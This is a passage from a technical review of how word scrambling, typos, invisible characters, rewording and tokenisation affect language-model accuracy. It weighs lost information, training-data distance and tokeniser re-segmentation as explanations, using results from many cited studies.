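The scores behind the word-prediction row were 14% to 44% on clean sentences and 0.6% to 2.5% after full scrambling. Feldman and colleagues point out that scrambling also makes a sentence ill-formed, so lost order may not be the whole cause. If lost order explains the harm, scrambling should do less harm in Russian than in English, because Russian marks subjects and objects with word endings and its word order therefore carries less information. In their results, though, the losses were similar. Multilingual BERT lost 97% of its accuracy in Russian and 93% in English, and XLM-R lost 96% and 98%. Accuracy this close to zero could hide a real difference. A milder scramble, which moved only content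 words, also harmed Russian more than English, but it displaced 27% of the Russian words and only 16% of the English ones. The comparison therefore neither supports nor refutes the explanation that lost order causes the harm.

In recent models, too, the harm depends on what the task uses. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave reasoning models altered chains of reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the answers. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% when the chain's words were shuffled, but at most 2.7% when they were replaced with random words. When the chain's tokens were shuffled, which breaks words apart, two models scored 1.3% and 3.3%. Finding an answer in a finished chain depends much more on having the right words than on their order, though solving the problem from a scrambled question might depend on both.

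### Restoring scrambled text

If models tolerate scrambled sentences because they can recover the original word order, scrambling should do the least harm to sentences whose order is easiest to recover. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) tested this in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* by training a model to unscramble sentences. The model restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only Sam can do the throwing, and 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", where both orders make sense.

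For a sentence $s$ and its scrambled version $t$, Chen and colleagues then estimated

$$\text{pmi}(s;t) = \log_2 \frac{q(s \mid t)}{p(s)},$$

where $q(s \mid t)$ is the probability that the reordering model gives to the original and $p(s)$ is the sentence's probability under an ordinary language model. A high value means that the scrambled words largely determine the original. Across seven tasks, RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, was more likely to give the same answer before and after scrambling when this value was high. The estimated effect was 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67, which just includes zero. The relation was steep for BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and for COPA, which asks which of two alternatives fits a premise. It was nearly flat for SST-2 and MRPC. This is the closest thing to a joint test of the two premises, and both come out as expected, with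 some statistical doubt about the overall effect.

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, compared perturbations by how well GPT-2 models could undo them. For each perturbation, they took models pretrained on text perturbed that way and fine-tuned them to restore the original sentences. Local shuffling permutes words within groups of three, and full shuffling permutes the whole sentence. Partial reversal inserts a marker at a random point and reverses everything after it. The table adds the most information about word order that each perturbation can hide, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders it can produce.

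| Perturbation | Bits hidden, 12-word sentence | Exactly restored, short sentences | Bits hidden, 47-word sentence | Exactly restored, long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reversal | 0 | 29% | 0 | 52% |
| Local shuffling | about 10 | 17% | about 40 | 25% |
| Full shuffling | about 29 | 23% | about 197 | 1% |

The models restored fewer of the long sentences when more bits were hidden. On the short sentences, they restored more after full shuffling than after local shuffling, even though full shuffling hides almost three times as much. Local shuffling scores slightly higher, at 0.53 against 0.51, on a measure that gives credit for each correctly recovered grammatical relation. Partial reversal is harder to explain by lost information, because a reader who knows the rule can undo it perfectly by reversing the words after the marker. The models had seen this rule throughout their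 training, but they restored only 29% of the short sentences and 52% of the long ones.

Most tasks also don't require a model to restore the exact original word order. Chen and colleagues' reordering model turned "Germany is the powerhouse of the EU" into "the powerhouse of the EU is Germany", which has the same meaning but would count as a failure under exact restoration. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that language models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but cannot put it back in its exact order, which people often can. Conversely, when given long, fully shuffled sentences, Mohammadi and colleagues' model wrote sentences in which related words were about as close together as in normal English, but the relations between words rarely matched those in the original.

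### Unreadable text and invisible changes

People and models differ in which text they can read. *Word Form Matters* (2025) summarises eye-tracking research in which readers cope with scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters of every word in passages from recent news. When asked to restore the original sentences, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, removed 95% of the edit distance between them and the scrambled versions. When asked questions about the scrambled passages, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that clean passages gave it over passages with random letters.

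Such results are consistent with the explanation, because a scrambled word still contains its letters. They show that the difficulty people have reading a text is a poor measure of how much information it has lost. The weaker models that Cao and colleagues tested did worse as fewer letters stayed in place, as the explanation predicts. For "octopus", there are 120 possible orders if the first and last letters are fixed, 720 if only the first is fixed and 2,520 if none is. GPT-4's restoration score stayed above 95% in all three conditions.

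Perturbations that people don't notice are a more serious problem. Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible Unicode characters after every visible character of the GSM8K problems. The text looks the same on a screen, and deleting the extra characters restores it exactly, so no information is lost. Qwen3-30B's accuracy still fell from 94.1% to 43.4% with one invisible character per visible one, to 4.7% with two and to 2.6% with three. With one invisible character per visible one, telling the model to remove the noise raised its accuracy to 66.0%, and showing it an example raised it to 78.8%.

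Milder perturbations can also do harm while leaving the content of the text intact. In Romanou and colleagues' test, extra spaces reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy more than deleting stop words did, although the spaces removed no letters. Some fluent rewordings and some changes to token boundaries alone are also harmful.

The explanation could be revised so that harm depends on how much information a particular model can extract, which invisible characters reduce. This version fits every case, but only because extractable information is now measured by the model's own performance. To predict harm in advance, it would need a separate account of why a model can extract the meaning of "rodlw" more easily than the meaning of "world" with invisible characters between its letters.

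## Distance from the training data

The second candidate explanation is that a perturbation does more harm the further it moves the input from the model's training text. A difference between training inputs and test inputs is usually called distribution shift. For example, adding an invisible character after every visible one in an arithmetic problem removes no information, but hardly any ordinary text looks like that.

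The explanation rests on three premises:

- Researchers can measure the distance without first looking at the harm.
- Perturbations differ in how far they move the text.
- Harm rises with the distance.

Distance from the training data is a circular explanation unless it is measured independently, because otherwise an input may be called "out of distribution" only because a model failed on it. For example, DeepSeek-Reasoner solved most of the arithmetic problems with shuffled letters, while Qwen3-0.6B solved almost none. One could conclude that shuffled words were familiar to DeepSeek-Reasoner and unfamiliar to Qwen3-0.6B, but one could have explained the reverse scores in the same way.

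### Perplexity, frequency and density

One measure of distance is the perplexity of the input under a language model. The more directly relevant quantity would be the probability of the whole text, but long texts are nearly always less probable than short ones, so researchers compare averages per token. If $x$ is the clean text and $x'$ the perturbed text, the distance that the perturbation adds is

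$$\text{NLL}(x') - \text{NLL}(x) = \log\frac{\text{perplexity}(x')}{\text{perplexity}(x)}.$$

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so adding predictable words to a text lowers it even if everything odd in the text remains. It also depends on subject matter, so a correct sentence about an obscure topic can have a higher perplexity than a misspelt cliché. The model used to compute perplexity is often not the one being tested, and may have been trained on different text. Even in the GPT-2 experiment, where NLL was computed with the tested model, random characters at a rate of 30% changed the output more than random tokens did but had a lower NLL.

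A second measure is frequency in the training text. Most sentences, perturbed or not, never occur there word for word, so researchers have to count smaller units. Word counts can't detect shuffling, because a shuffled sentence contains the same words. If frequency explains the harm from misspellings, common ones should do less harm than arbitrary typos. Existing results are mixed. Common misspellings harmed BERT more than keyboard typos did on the TREC questions, but they harmed LLaDA much less than transposed characters did on mathematics problems, perhaps partly because the misspellings left the numerals unchanged. Both comparisons are indirect, because they assume that the listed misspellings are the more frequent ones in the training text. A direct test would count each misspelling in a model's pretraining text and check whether rarer ones do more harm when the edits are equally large.

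The third measure represents each whole text as a vector, called an embedding. A perturbed text is far from the training data if few training texts have vectors near its own. The result depends on the model that makes the vectors. That model may place a misspelt sentence near the clean one because both have the same topic, or the misspelling may impair it too. If the tested model itself makes the vectors, a large shift in the vector may be part of its reaction to the perturbation, which the fifth candidate explanation covers.

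### Fluent edits and corrupted text

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports that fluent rewording that preserves meaning harms models more than misspellings or odd capitalisation do, the opposite of what we would expect if harm rose with distance from the training data. The study used GPT-4o to apply up to 17 kinds of small edit to items from six tasks: finding names in a sentence, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, spotting contradictions in a dialogue, judging the sentiment of film reviews, solving school arithmetic problems and following instructions. Each kind of edit had about 100 items per task, and human checkers removed items that no longer had a clear answer. The study tested eight models on the first four tasks and the five largest of them on all six.

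Their score counts how often an edit changes whether the model is right. If $o_i$ is 1 when the model answers original item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the same for the edited item, then over $N$ items

$$U = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|.$$

For finding names, $o_i$ and $m_i$ are scores between 0 and 1. Averaging the published results over the six tasks, with equal weight for each, gives these figures:

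| Edit | Example | $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | fantastic → fantstic | 4.0 |
| Punctuation | so little movie → so littlemovie | 4.2 |
| Capitalisation | The professor → The pRoFeSsOr | 6.0 |
| Casual style | watching a child suffer → seeing a kid suffer | 8.7 |
| Singlish (Singaporean creole English) | He would not say no → He dun wan say no | 9.6 |
| Passive voice | Billy beat Tommy → Tommy was beaten by Billy | 10.0 |
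| Negation | They were afraid → They were not afraid | 19.5 |

Negation has by far the highest score, but it tests something other than distance from the training data. It changed the correct answer for 53% of the film reviews, 41% of the dialogues and 49% of the pronoun questions. A model can fail these items by overlooking "not", even when the sentence is ordinary. On the arithmetic problems, $U$ also fell less for negation than for other edits as Llama 3.1 grew. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions, it fell from 10 to 2 for spelling and from 16 to 6 for casual style, but only from 22 to 17 for negation, and it was 18 for negation in the largest version. Edits that swap two people's roles in a sentence should be grouped with negation, since they changed the correct answer for 82% of the pronoun questions.

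The edits to voice, style and dialect do not change the correct answer, yet they score higher than the spelling edits. This counts against the explanation only if the edited text is closer to the training data than misspelt text is, which Otmakhova and colleagues did not measure. Passive sentences are very likely closer, but this is doubtful for Singlish, which is probably much rarer than standard English in the training text. The high score for dialect may therefore even support the explanation.

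The edits also differ in size, since a misspelling changes one or two letters while a change of style or dialect can alter most of a sentence. Comparing only single-word edits removes much of this difference. On the four tasks used to test all eight models, the average $U$ was 4.3 for misspellings, 4.5 for compounds (such as "brand-new" for "new") and 3.7 for words with a prefix or suffix (such as "assassinated" for "killed"). With about 100 items per test, these differences are too small to be meaningful, so replacing a word fluently is about as disruptive as misspelling one. The explanation predicts that misspellings should do more harm, so these results still conflict with it, but much less than the contrast between spelling and style suggests.

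$U$ counts corrected answers as well as newly wrong ones, so a high value need not mean harm. When Otmakhova and colleagues replaced names with ones from regions that are probably underrepresented in training text, $U$ on the name-finding task was 25.8, the highest of any edit on that task. Most of the changed answers were improvements because the models usually identified the replacement names more accurately, so moving away from the training data seems to have helped.

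### Reworded search queries

Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) measured both distance and harm in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds documents that match a user's query, and a language model uses them to answer it. Perçin and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite queries in a more formal tone, with redundant information or with added ambiguity. They also put keyboard typos into 10% or 25% of the words. Measured with GPT2-Large, the rewritten queries had a lower average perplexity than the originals, and the queries with typos had a higher one.

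The table shows the percentage of relevant documents among the first five results. BGE-base is a neural retriever that compares embeddings. BM25 is a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Query | Perplexity | BGE-base, Natural Questions | BM25, Natural Questions | BGE-base, BioASQ | BM25, BioASQ |
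|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 64.59 | 35.87 | 36.06 | 45.22 |
| Formal tone | lower | 61.65 | 32.80 | 34.82 | 37.89 |
| Redundant information | lower | 55.10 | 23.64 | 33.01 | 25.01 |
| Added ambiguity | lower | 51.60 | 23.55 | 30.24 | 33.37 |
| Typos in 10% of words | higher | 50.04 | 25.87 | 30.43 | 35.94 |
| Typos in 25% of words | higher | 34.35 | 17.12 | 27.83 | 29.87 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that the losses do not come from how natural the queries are to a language model. This holds for the rewritten queries, on which retrievers lost accuracy even though perplexity fell. On Natural Questions, BGE-base lost 13.0 points when ambiguity was added and 14.6 when 10% of the words had typos, although the ambiguity lowered perplexity and the typos raised it. But the conclusion is too broad for typos, because typos in 25% of the words raised perplexity and did the most harm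 in ten of the twelve combinations of retriever and dataset, as the distance explanation predicts.

Lost information accounts for part of the pattern. The ambiguous versions replace specific words with general ones, such as "rapper" with "artist", which gives the retriever less information about what to find. The formal versions keep nearly all the information and did the least harm in eleven of the twelve combinations. BM25 is a useful control because it has no neural network and is not trained on ordinary prose. A typo harms it only because "festivel" no longer matches "festival". BM25 also lost 10 points when 10% of the words had typos, so a loss of this size can occur without any departure from a training distribution.

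The redundant queries may also have low perplexity partly because they are long. One rewrite turned the eight words "when does the cannes film festival take place" into 42 words about an "internationally renowned event" in a "picturesque city". Many of the added words are easy to predict, which lowers the average, but few people would type such a query. GPT2-Large and the retrievers were also trained on different text, so a query can resemble the training data of one but not the other.

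Perçin and colleagues also measured how similar each altered query's embedding was to the original's. This measures distance from the clean query, not from the training data, but it predicted harm no better. The redundant queries were furthest from the originals, although ambiguity and the heavier typos often did more harm. The formal queries and those with 10% typos were closest, yet the typos reduced BGE-base's performance on Natural Questions about five times as much as the formal wording did.

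Typos considerably lowered the scores of language models with seven or eight billion parameters when the models had to answer from memory. When the same queries came with the correct documents, the models mostly recovered, especially when 10% of the words had typos. A measure based only on the query has difficulty explaining this difference, because the typos were equally unusual in both conditions. The documents gave the models another source for the words and facts they needed.

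### One added word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) made a much smaller edit, adding a single word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or mildly, moderately or strongly insulting. Seven models had to answer with exactly one token.

Accuracy was lower with the random words than with the polite ones in six of the seven models. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, answered 59.1% of the unaltered questions correctly, 59.9% with a polite word and 45.9% with a random one. This fits the distance explanation, since "please" presumably follows a question far more often than "banana" does. The exception is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy fell slightly more with polite words than with random ones. Random nouns may also do harm because a model could take "banana" to be part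 of the question.

Shimgekar and colleagues then related each word's toxicity, as rated by an automated tool, to the model's accuracy and two measures of its uncertainty. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The second is the perplexity of the model's answer, rather than of the question.

| Question set | Effect on accuracy | Effect on entropy | Effect on perplexity of the answer |
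|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | −0.004 | +0.071 | −0.020 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | −0.004 | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | −0.003 | +0.059 | −0.002 (not significant) |

As toxicity rises, accuracy falls and entropy rises, but the perplexity of the answer falls slightly. Perplexity can fall while entropy rises because the perplexity of a one-token answer with probability $p$ is $1/p$, whereas entropy depends on the probabilities of all the candidates. Suppose a model first gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, and then gives one answer 0.55 and 45 others 0.01 each. The perplexity of its top answer falls from 2 to 1.82, and entropy rises from 0.69 to 2.40 nats.

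This perplexity describes the answer, so it does not show how far the question was from the training data. A drop in it alongside accuracy is not evidence for or against distribution shift, though a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence against. The effects are also small, and they shrank further and mostly lost statistical significance when the models could answer at length instead of in one token.

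### Adding the missing exposure

A more direct test is to change the training data. If a perturbation harms a model because the model has rarely seen such text, training it on more of that text should reduce the harm. In *We're Calling an Intervention*, Srivastava and Chiang (2024) applied nine regular changes to English sentences from Wikipedia. They then trained BERT further to fill in one hidden word per sentence, using 264, 2,641 or 26,415 altered sentences. They tested it on 931 other sentences altered in the same way, always hiding a word that all nine changes affect.

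The table gives the percentage of hidden tokens that BERT predicted correctly in unaltered text and in text with each of seven changes. The other two changes mainly affect where the tokeniser splits words.

| Change | Illustration | No further training | 264 sentences | 2,641 | 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | boots | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 |
| Each letter replaced by the next in the alphabet | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
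| Similar consonants exchanged, such as "p" and "b" | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Pig Latin | boots → ootsbay | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 |
| Grammatical endings dropped | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Prefixes and suffixes exchanged | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Words replaced by narrower terms | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Words replaced by opposites | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

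Training on altered text helped with every change, as the explanation predicts, but adding more data helped much more with some changes than with others. Going from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences added 20.1 points for narrower terms and 10.5 for opposites, but only 3.5 for exchanged consonants and 0.8 for the shifted alphabet. The multilingual version of BERT showed the same contrast. With the most data, it reached 28.9% for narrower terms and 33.6% for opposites, compared with 13.2% for exchanged consonants and 5.2% for the shifted alphabet.

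Lack of exposure alone doesn't easily explain why the shifted alphabet was the hardest change to learn. BERT initially scored close to zero on all of these changes and then saw the same number of altered sentences for each. The shifted alphabet is also the simplest to describe, since 26 letter substitutions cover every word and reversing them restores the text exactly. Narrower terms have to be learned word by word. Srivastava and Chiang blame tokenisation. Respelling a word changes its tokens, so BERT can't simply learn which letter replaces which.

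Several features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Each figure comes from a single training run, and some scores fell by a few points with more data, so the 3.5-point gain for exchanged consonants may be partly noise. The gap between that gain and the 20.1-point gain for narrower terms is too large to be noise. Further training also lowered the score on unaltered text from 58.8% to 47.7%. As a share of the score on unaltered text, the score for exchanged consonants rose from 31.5% to 39.4% with the last increase in data, and the score for narrower terms rose from 19.6% to 62.0%, so the contrast remains. The near-zero starting scores suggest that BERT had to supply the altered form of the hidden word, which is harder than understanding altered text.

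Srivastava and Chiang's further training adjusted only BERT's attention weights, which combine information from different tokens. Everything else stayed fixed, including the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. This may be a particular problem for respelled words, which reach BERT as unfamiliar combinations of tokens. The training also used only 26,415 sentences, very few compared with pretraining. By contrast, Sperduti and Moreo trained a model from scratch on words with sorted inner letters, and it performed almost as well as their model trained on clean text. Early and extensive exposure can therefore remove most of the harm from at least one change of spelling. A small amount of later exposure helps much less with spelling than with vocabulary, and how often a model has seen a type of text cannot explain that difference.

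### Changes in what the text predicts

Defenders of the explanation have a reply to most of this evidence. Perplexity is a poor proxy, as the redundant queries suggest, so its failure to predict harm doesn't show that distance is irrelevant. They can also argue that the wrong kind of shift is under examination. The probability of meeting a text $x$ with the correct answer $y$ is

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x).$$

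Perplexity and frequency concern only $p(x)$, how common the text is. A shift in $p(x)$ alone is called covariate shift, and Otmakhova and colleagues classify all their edits this way. This is correct even for negation. "They were not afraid" has a different correct answer from "They were afraid", but the rule that connects texts to answers has not changed.

However, a model may have learned a simpler rule that relies on a cue $c$, such as a capital letter as a sign of a name. The cue predicts the answer well in ordinary text, but not in text like "The pRoFeSsOr". The perturbation therefore changes $p(y \mid c)$, the probability of the answer $y$ given the cue, and this change could matter more than how rare the text is.

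This version of the explanation can account for differences between tasks, which a single distance for each text cannot. Changing capitalisation gave an average $U$ of 11.5 for finding names and 2.5 for judging film reviews. Changing sentences to the passive gave 26.2 for pronoun questions and between 2.6 and 9.8 for the other five tasks. Passive sentences are common in any large body of text, but the passive reverses the order of the two people in a sentence, so a model that relies on order to decide who "he" is will often change its answer. Otmakhova and colleagues did not test whether the models rely on order this way.

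This version can also become circular if an experimenter infers the cue from the failure it is meant to explain. The experimenter could avoid this by measuring how well capital letters predict names in the training sentences and using that measurement to predict the harm from changing capitalisation. But different models can learn different cues from the same sentences. After Otmakhova and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on the same name-finding data, changing the capitalisation gave a $U$ of 0.9 for BERT and 19.3 for GPT-2.

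## Splitting of altered words by the tokeniser

Srivastava and Chiang found that BERT learned new vocabulary more easily than new spellings, and they attributed the difference to tokenisation. The re-segmentation explanation, which extends this idea to perturbations in general, is that a perturbation does more harm when it changes more of the tokens a model receives. Anyone with the tokeniser can count the changed tokens without running the model, so this explanation is less likely to be circular than one based on distance from the training data.

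### One word before and after a typo

A byte-pair tokeniser starts from the letters of a word and joins adjacent pieces in an order learned from its training text. GPT-4o's tokeniser joins "doctor" into a single token. The typo "doctro" swaps the last two letters, so no join that needs "or" can happen, and the tokeniser stops at two tokens, "doct" and "ro".

The token-edit distance between "doctor" and "doctro" is 2 when the tokeniser splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", because "doct" replaces "doctor" and "ro" is an extra token. The distance is 3 with Llama 3.2's tokeniser, which splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro".

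These changes can matter because the vocabulary entry for "doct" does not record that it shares four letters with "doctor". The model can connect the two only if it has learned from other text how such pieces combine.

Deleting the word is a smaller change by this measure than misspelling it. If every word in "The doctor is late" is one token, deleting "doctor" removes one token and changes no others, so the distance is 1. A person can still read "The doctro is late" but cannot tell from "The is late" who is late. The typo should therefore do more harm if re-segmentation is the cause, and the deletion should do more harm if the cause is loss of information.

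Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Tokenization Falling Short*, where they called such problems the "curse of tokenization". They added character-level and token-level errors to questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. The Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4 models they tested were more sensitive to the character-level errors. Larger models did better but still made mistakes. The greater sensitivity to character-level errors fits the explanation, though error rates per character and per token are not equivalent.

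### Character noise and word dropout

Tao and colleagues give the most detailed case for re-segmentation. They compared random replacement of characters (character noise) with word dropout, each at a perturbation rate $e$. They tested nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a single vector, and 18 language models that predict the next token, drawn from nine families and ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

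An embedding model's score was the agreement between its vectors and human judgements of how similar two sentences are. Tao and colleagues fitted the retention of this score with the curve

$$\text{retention}(e) = A\,\exp(-ke) + (1 - A).$$

The decay rate $k$ determines how quickly the score falls as the perturbation rate rises, and $1 - A$ is the share of the score that remains however much noise is added. For all nine models $A$ was about 1, so retention is roughly $\exp(-ke)$ and $k$ alone describes each model's response.

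| Measure | Word dropout | Character noise |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate $k$, nine embedding models | 1.41–1.57 | 5.68–8.70 |
| Retention at a rate of 10%, same models | 87–89% | 51–63% |
| Token-edit distance per clean token at 10%, five tokenisers | 0.09–0.11 | 0.66–0.86 |
| Tokens changed by one edit | 1.0–1.7 | 2.7–3.7 |
| Spread between the nine embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| Spread between the 18 language models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

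The curve fits word dropout well. For character noise at a rate of 10%, the fitted decay rates imply retention of 42–57%, below the measured 51–63%. Comparing the decay rates therefore somewhat exaggerates the difference in harm at this rate.

The ratio of token-edit distances also needs careful interpretation, because character noise makes several times as many edits as word deletion at the same rate. This is because a text has several times as many characters as words. A single character edit changes only about two or three times as many tokens as a single word deletion.

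### Harm to models and differences between them

The paper's main finding is about how much models differ from one another under a perturbation, not how much harm the perturbation does. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of retention across models divided by the mean, averaged over the perturbation rates. A perturbation that halved every model's score would do great harm but have no spread.

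Two perturbations can do fairly similar harm on average but differ in how much that harm varies between models. Word dropout at a rate of 30% left the embedding models with 63–65% of their clean scores, a spread of two percentage points. Character noise at 10% left them with 51–63%, a spread of twelve points.

Tao and colleagues attribute the wider spread under character noise to differences in how tokenisers split corrupted words. Among embedding models that share a tokeniser, the spread fell from 14.2% to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. However, the models in each group are also built on the same type of pretrained model, which weakens this evidence.

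They also varied re-segmentation directly by corrupting blocks of neighbouring characters while keeping the share of corrupted characters fixed. As the blocks grew from 1 to 12 characters, token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This result again concerns the spread between models rather than the harm to them. Longer blocks also affect fewer words, since a block of 12 characters touches two or three words, while 12 scattered characters in a long text would touch about ten.

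Their results are also evidence against using token-edit distance to predict which models are harmed most. Among the nine embedding models, GTR-T5's tokeniser had the largest distance under character noise, at 0.86 per clean token compared with 0.72 for the WordPiece tokeniser that several of the others use. Yet GTR-T5 was harmed the least, with the lowest decay rate.

Most of the variation in harm across the language models also occurs among models that split the corrupted text in the same way. At a character rate of 10%, JS divergence between the clean and noisy predictions ranged from 0.241 to 0.363 across all 18 models, and from 0.266 to 0.363 across the seven Qwen2.5 models, which share a tokeniser.

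### The number of words affected

Much of the gap between character noise and word dropout could arise simply because character noise reaches more words. A rough calculation, which Tao and colleagues do not make, is to treat the 41% of five-letter words altered at a character rate of 10% as if they were missing, and to apply the decay rate for word dropout:

$$\exp(-1.5 \times 0.41) \approx 0.54.$$

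This predicts 54% retention, which is within the observed range of 51–63%. The prediction would be 60% if every word had four letters and 50% if every word had six. Character noise therefore does about as much harm as deleting every word it alters.

This agreement accounts for most of the gap at equal nominal rates without assuming any difference in harm per word. It does not explain why these embedding models lose about as much from a word with one wrong letter as from a missing word, even though the misspelt word still contains most of its information and a person can usually read it. Re-segmentation may explain this loss. If the pieces of a misspelt word mean little to the model, it cannot make much use of the remaining letters.

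Tao and colleagues also acknowledge a limit to their measure, which is that word edits cause three times as much displacement as spelling edits at equal token-edit distance. They suggest that removing a content word has a larger effect than respelling one, even when the same number of tokens change. Token-edit distance therefore can't serve as a common scale of harm for both kinds of edit.

Combining this figure with the number of tokens changed per edit gives a result close to the calculation above. Deleting a word changes 1.0–1.7 tokens, each with about three times the effect of a token changed by a character edit. One deletion is therefore equivalent to 3.0–5.1 tokens changed by character edits, and one character edit changes 2.7–3.7 tokens. If displacement grows in proportion to distance, deleting a word and misspelling it move the representation by broadly similar amounts.

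### Models that read characters

If re-segmentation makes misspelt words hard to use, character noise should do less harm to a model that receives each character as a separate token, because replacing one character then changes only one token.

Tao and colleagues tested this with CANINE, a model that reads characters. They trained CANINE and three models that read word pieces (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) in the same way to produce sentence embeddings. With character noise at a rate of 10%, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the other three kept 49–55% (53% on average). Under word dropout, all four kept between 85% and 90%, so CANINE's advantage was specific to character noise.

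On the word-dropout curve with $k = 1.5$, CANINE's retention of 70% corresponds to losing about 24% of the words, well below the 41% that the noise alters, so altering a word harms CANINE less than removing it. For the three other models, an average retention of 53% corresponds to losing 42% of the words, so altering a word harms them about as much as removing it. The comparison suggests that tokenisation adds to the harm beyond what the number of affected words would explain. But CANINE also differs from the other models in architecture and pretraining, which may explain some of its advantage.

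Korean provides a second test, because each written syllable is a block of smaller letters called jamo, and a tokeniser can use units of several sizes. *KOMBO* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with typos added at rates from 0% to 40%. Models with larger tokens were highly vulnerable to the typos, while the performance of models that read syllable blocks or jamo declined gradually.

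Models that read characters can also be vulnerable to typos. Belinkov and Bisk's French translation system built its representation of each word from characters, so no tokeniser could split an altered word into unfamiliar pieces, but it still lost most of its score when every word had one keyboard typo.

### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

CANINE and BERT differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the tokeniser's effect. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) solved much of this problem by training 14 language models that differ only in their tokenisers. Each model has about one billion parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Any token that appeared in more than one vocabulary started training with the same vector in each of those models.

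The test consists of easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of Japan is", and nearly 5,000 examples that include altered versions. Altıntaş and colleagues measure the share of clean accuracy that a perturbation removes. Noise in English, such as typos, deleted letters, missing spaces and scanning errors, removed 15% on average, while noise in the other four languages removed 21%.

The table covers seven of the 14 tokenisers. The distances follow from the splits that Altıntaş and colleagues list for "doctro". All but ByT5, which uses one token per byte, encode "doctor" as a single token.

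| Tokeniser | Split of "doctro" | Token-edit distance | Accuracy lost to English typos | Accuracy lost to all English noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doct, ro | 2 | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | doct, ro | 2 | 18% | 14% |
| Tekken | doct, ro | 2 | 11% | 14% |
| Aya | doct, ro | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| mBERT | doc, tro | 2 | 11% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | do, ct, ro | 3 | 8% | 15% |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, r, o | 2 | 17% | 14% |

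Four tokenisers split "doctro" identically, yet the models that use them lost between 10% and 24% of their accuracy to typos. One word can't represent a whole tokeniser, and much of this variation is probably chance. The English part has 1,180 examples across 42 types of perturbation, or about 28 per type, so one answer changes the score for a type by three or four percentage points.

The figures for all English noise are steadier, but they also differ less between tokenisers, ranging from 10% to 19% across the 14. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained the Llama 3.2 version from three random starting points, the loss to English noise varied by five points with the same tokeniser.

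ByT5 is the most direct test of re-segmentation in this set, because a typo cannot regroup its tokens. It lost the least on English spelling mistakes, at 6% compared with an average of 14%. On English noise as a whole it lost 14%, close to the average, and on keyboard errors it lost 19%, slightly more than the average of 18%. It may have been at a disadvantage, because its 100 billion tokens covered only 100 gigabytes of text, while the same number covered 471 gigabytes for the model with Gemma 2's tokeniser.

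TokenMonster had the best overall result, losing 10% to English noise and 17% on average across all categories. The other 13 tokenisers averaged between 22% and 27%. TokenMonster has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that it does well because it limits how many ways the same word can appear. Many tokenisers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster treats them alike. But its model was also the least accurate on clean questions, at 76% compared with an average of 84%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

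### Whole words and smaller pieces

Altıntaş and colleagues observe that tokenisers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise. When "doctor" is a single token, a typo replaces it with unfamiliar pieces. When a tokeniser already splits the word into small pieces, a typo leaves many of them unchanged. The typo "doctro" has a token-edit distance of 2 for both ByT5 and GPT-4o's tokeniser, but four of ByT5's six tokens stay in place and none of GPT-4o's do. The share of a word's tokens that stays the same may therefore matter more than the number that change.

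*SuTRA* (2026), which proposes a tokeniser built around word roots, measures a similar quantity. It divides the number of tokens that the original and altered words share by the number that appear in either. For words altered by typos or changed endings, this overlap was 0.39 in Hindi, 0.31 in Marathi and 0.32 in Gujarati with a byte-pair tokeniser.

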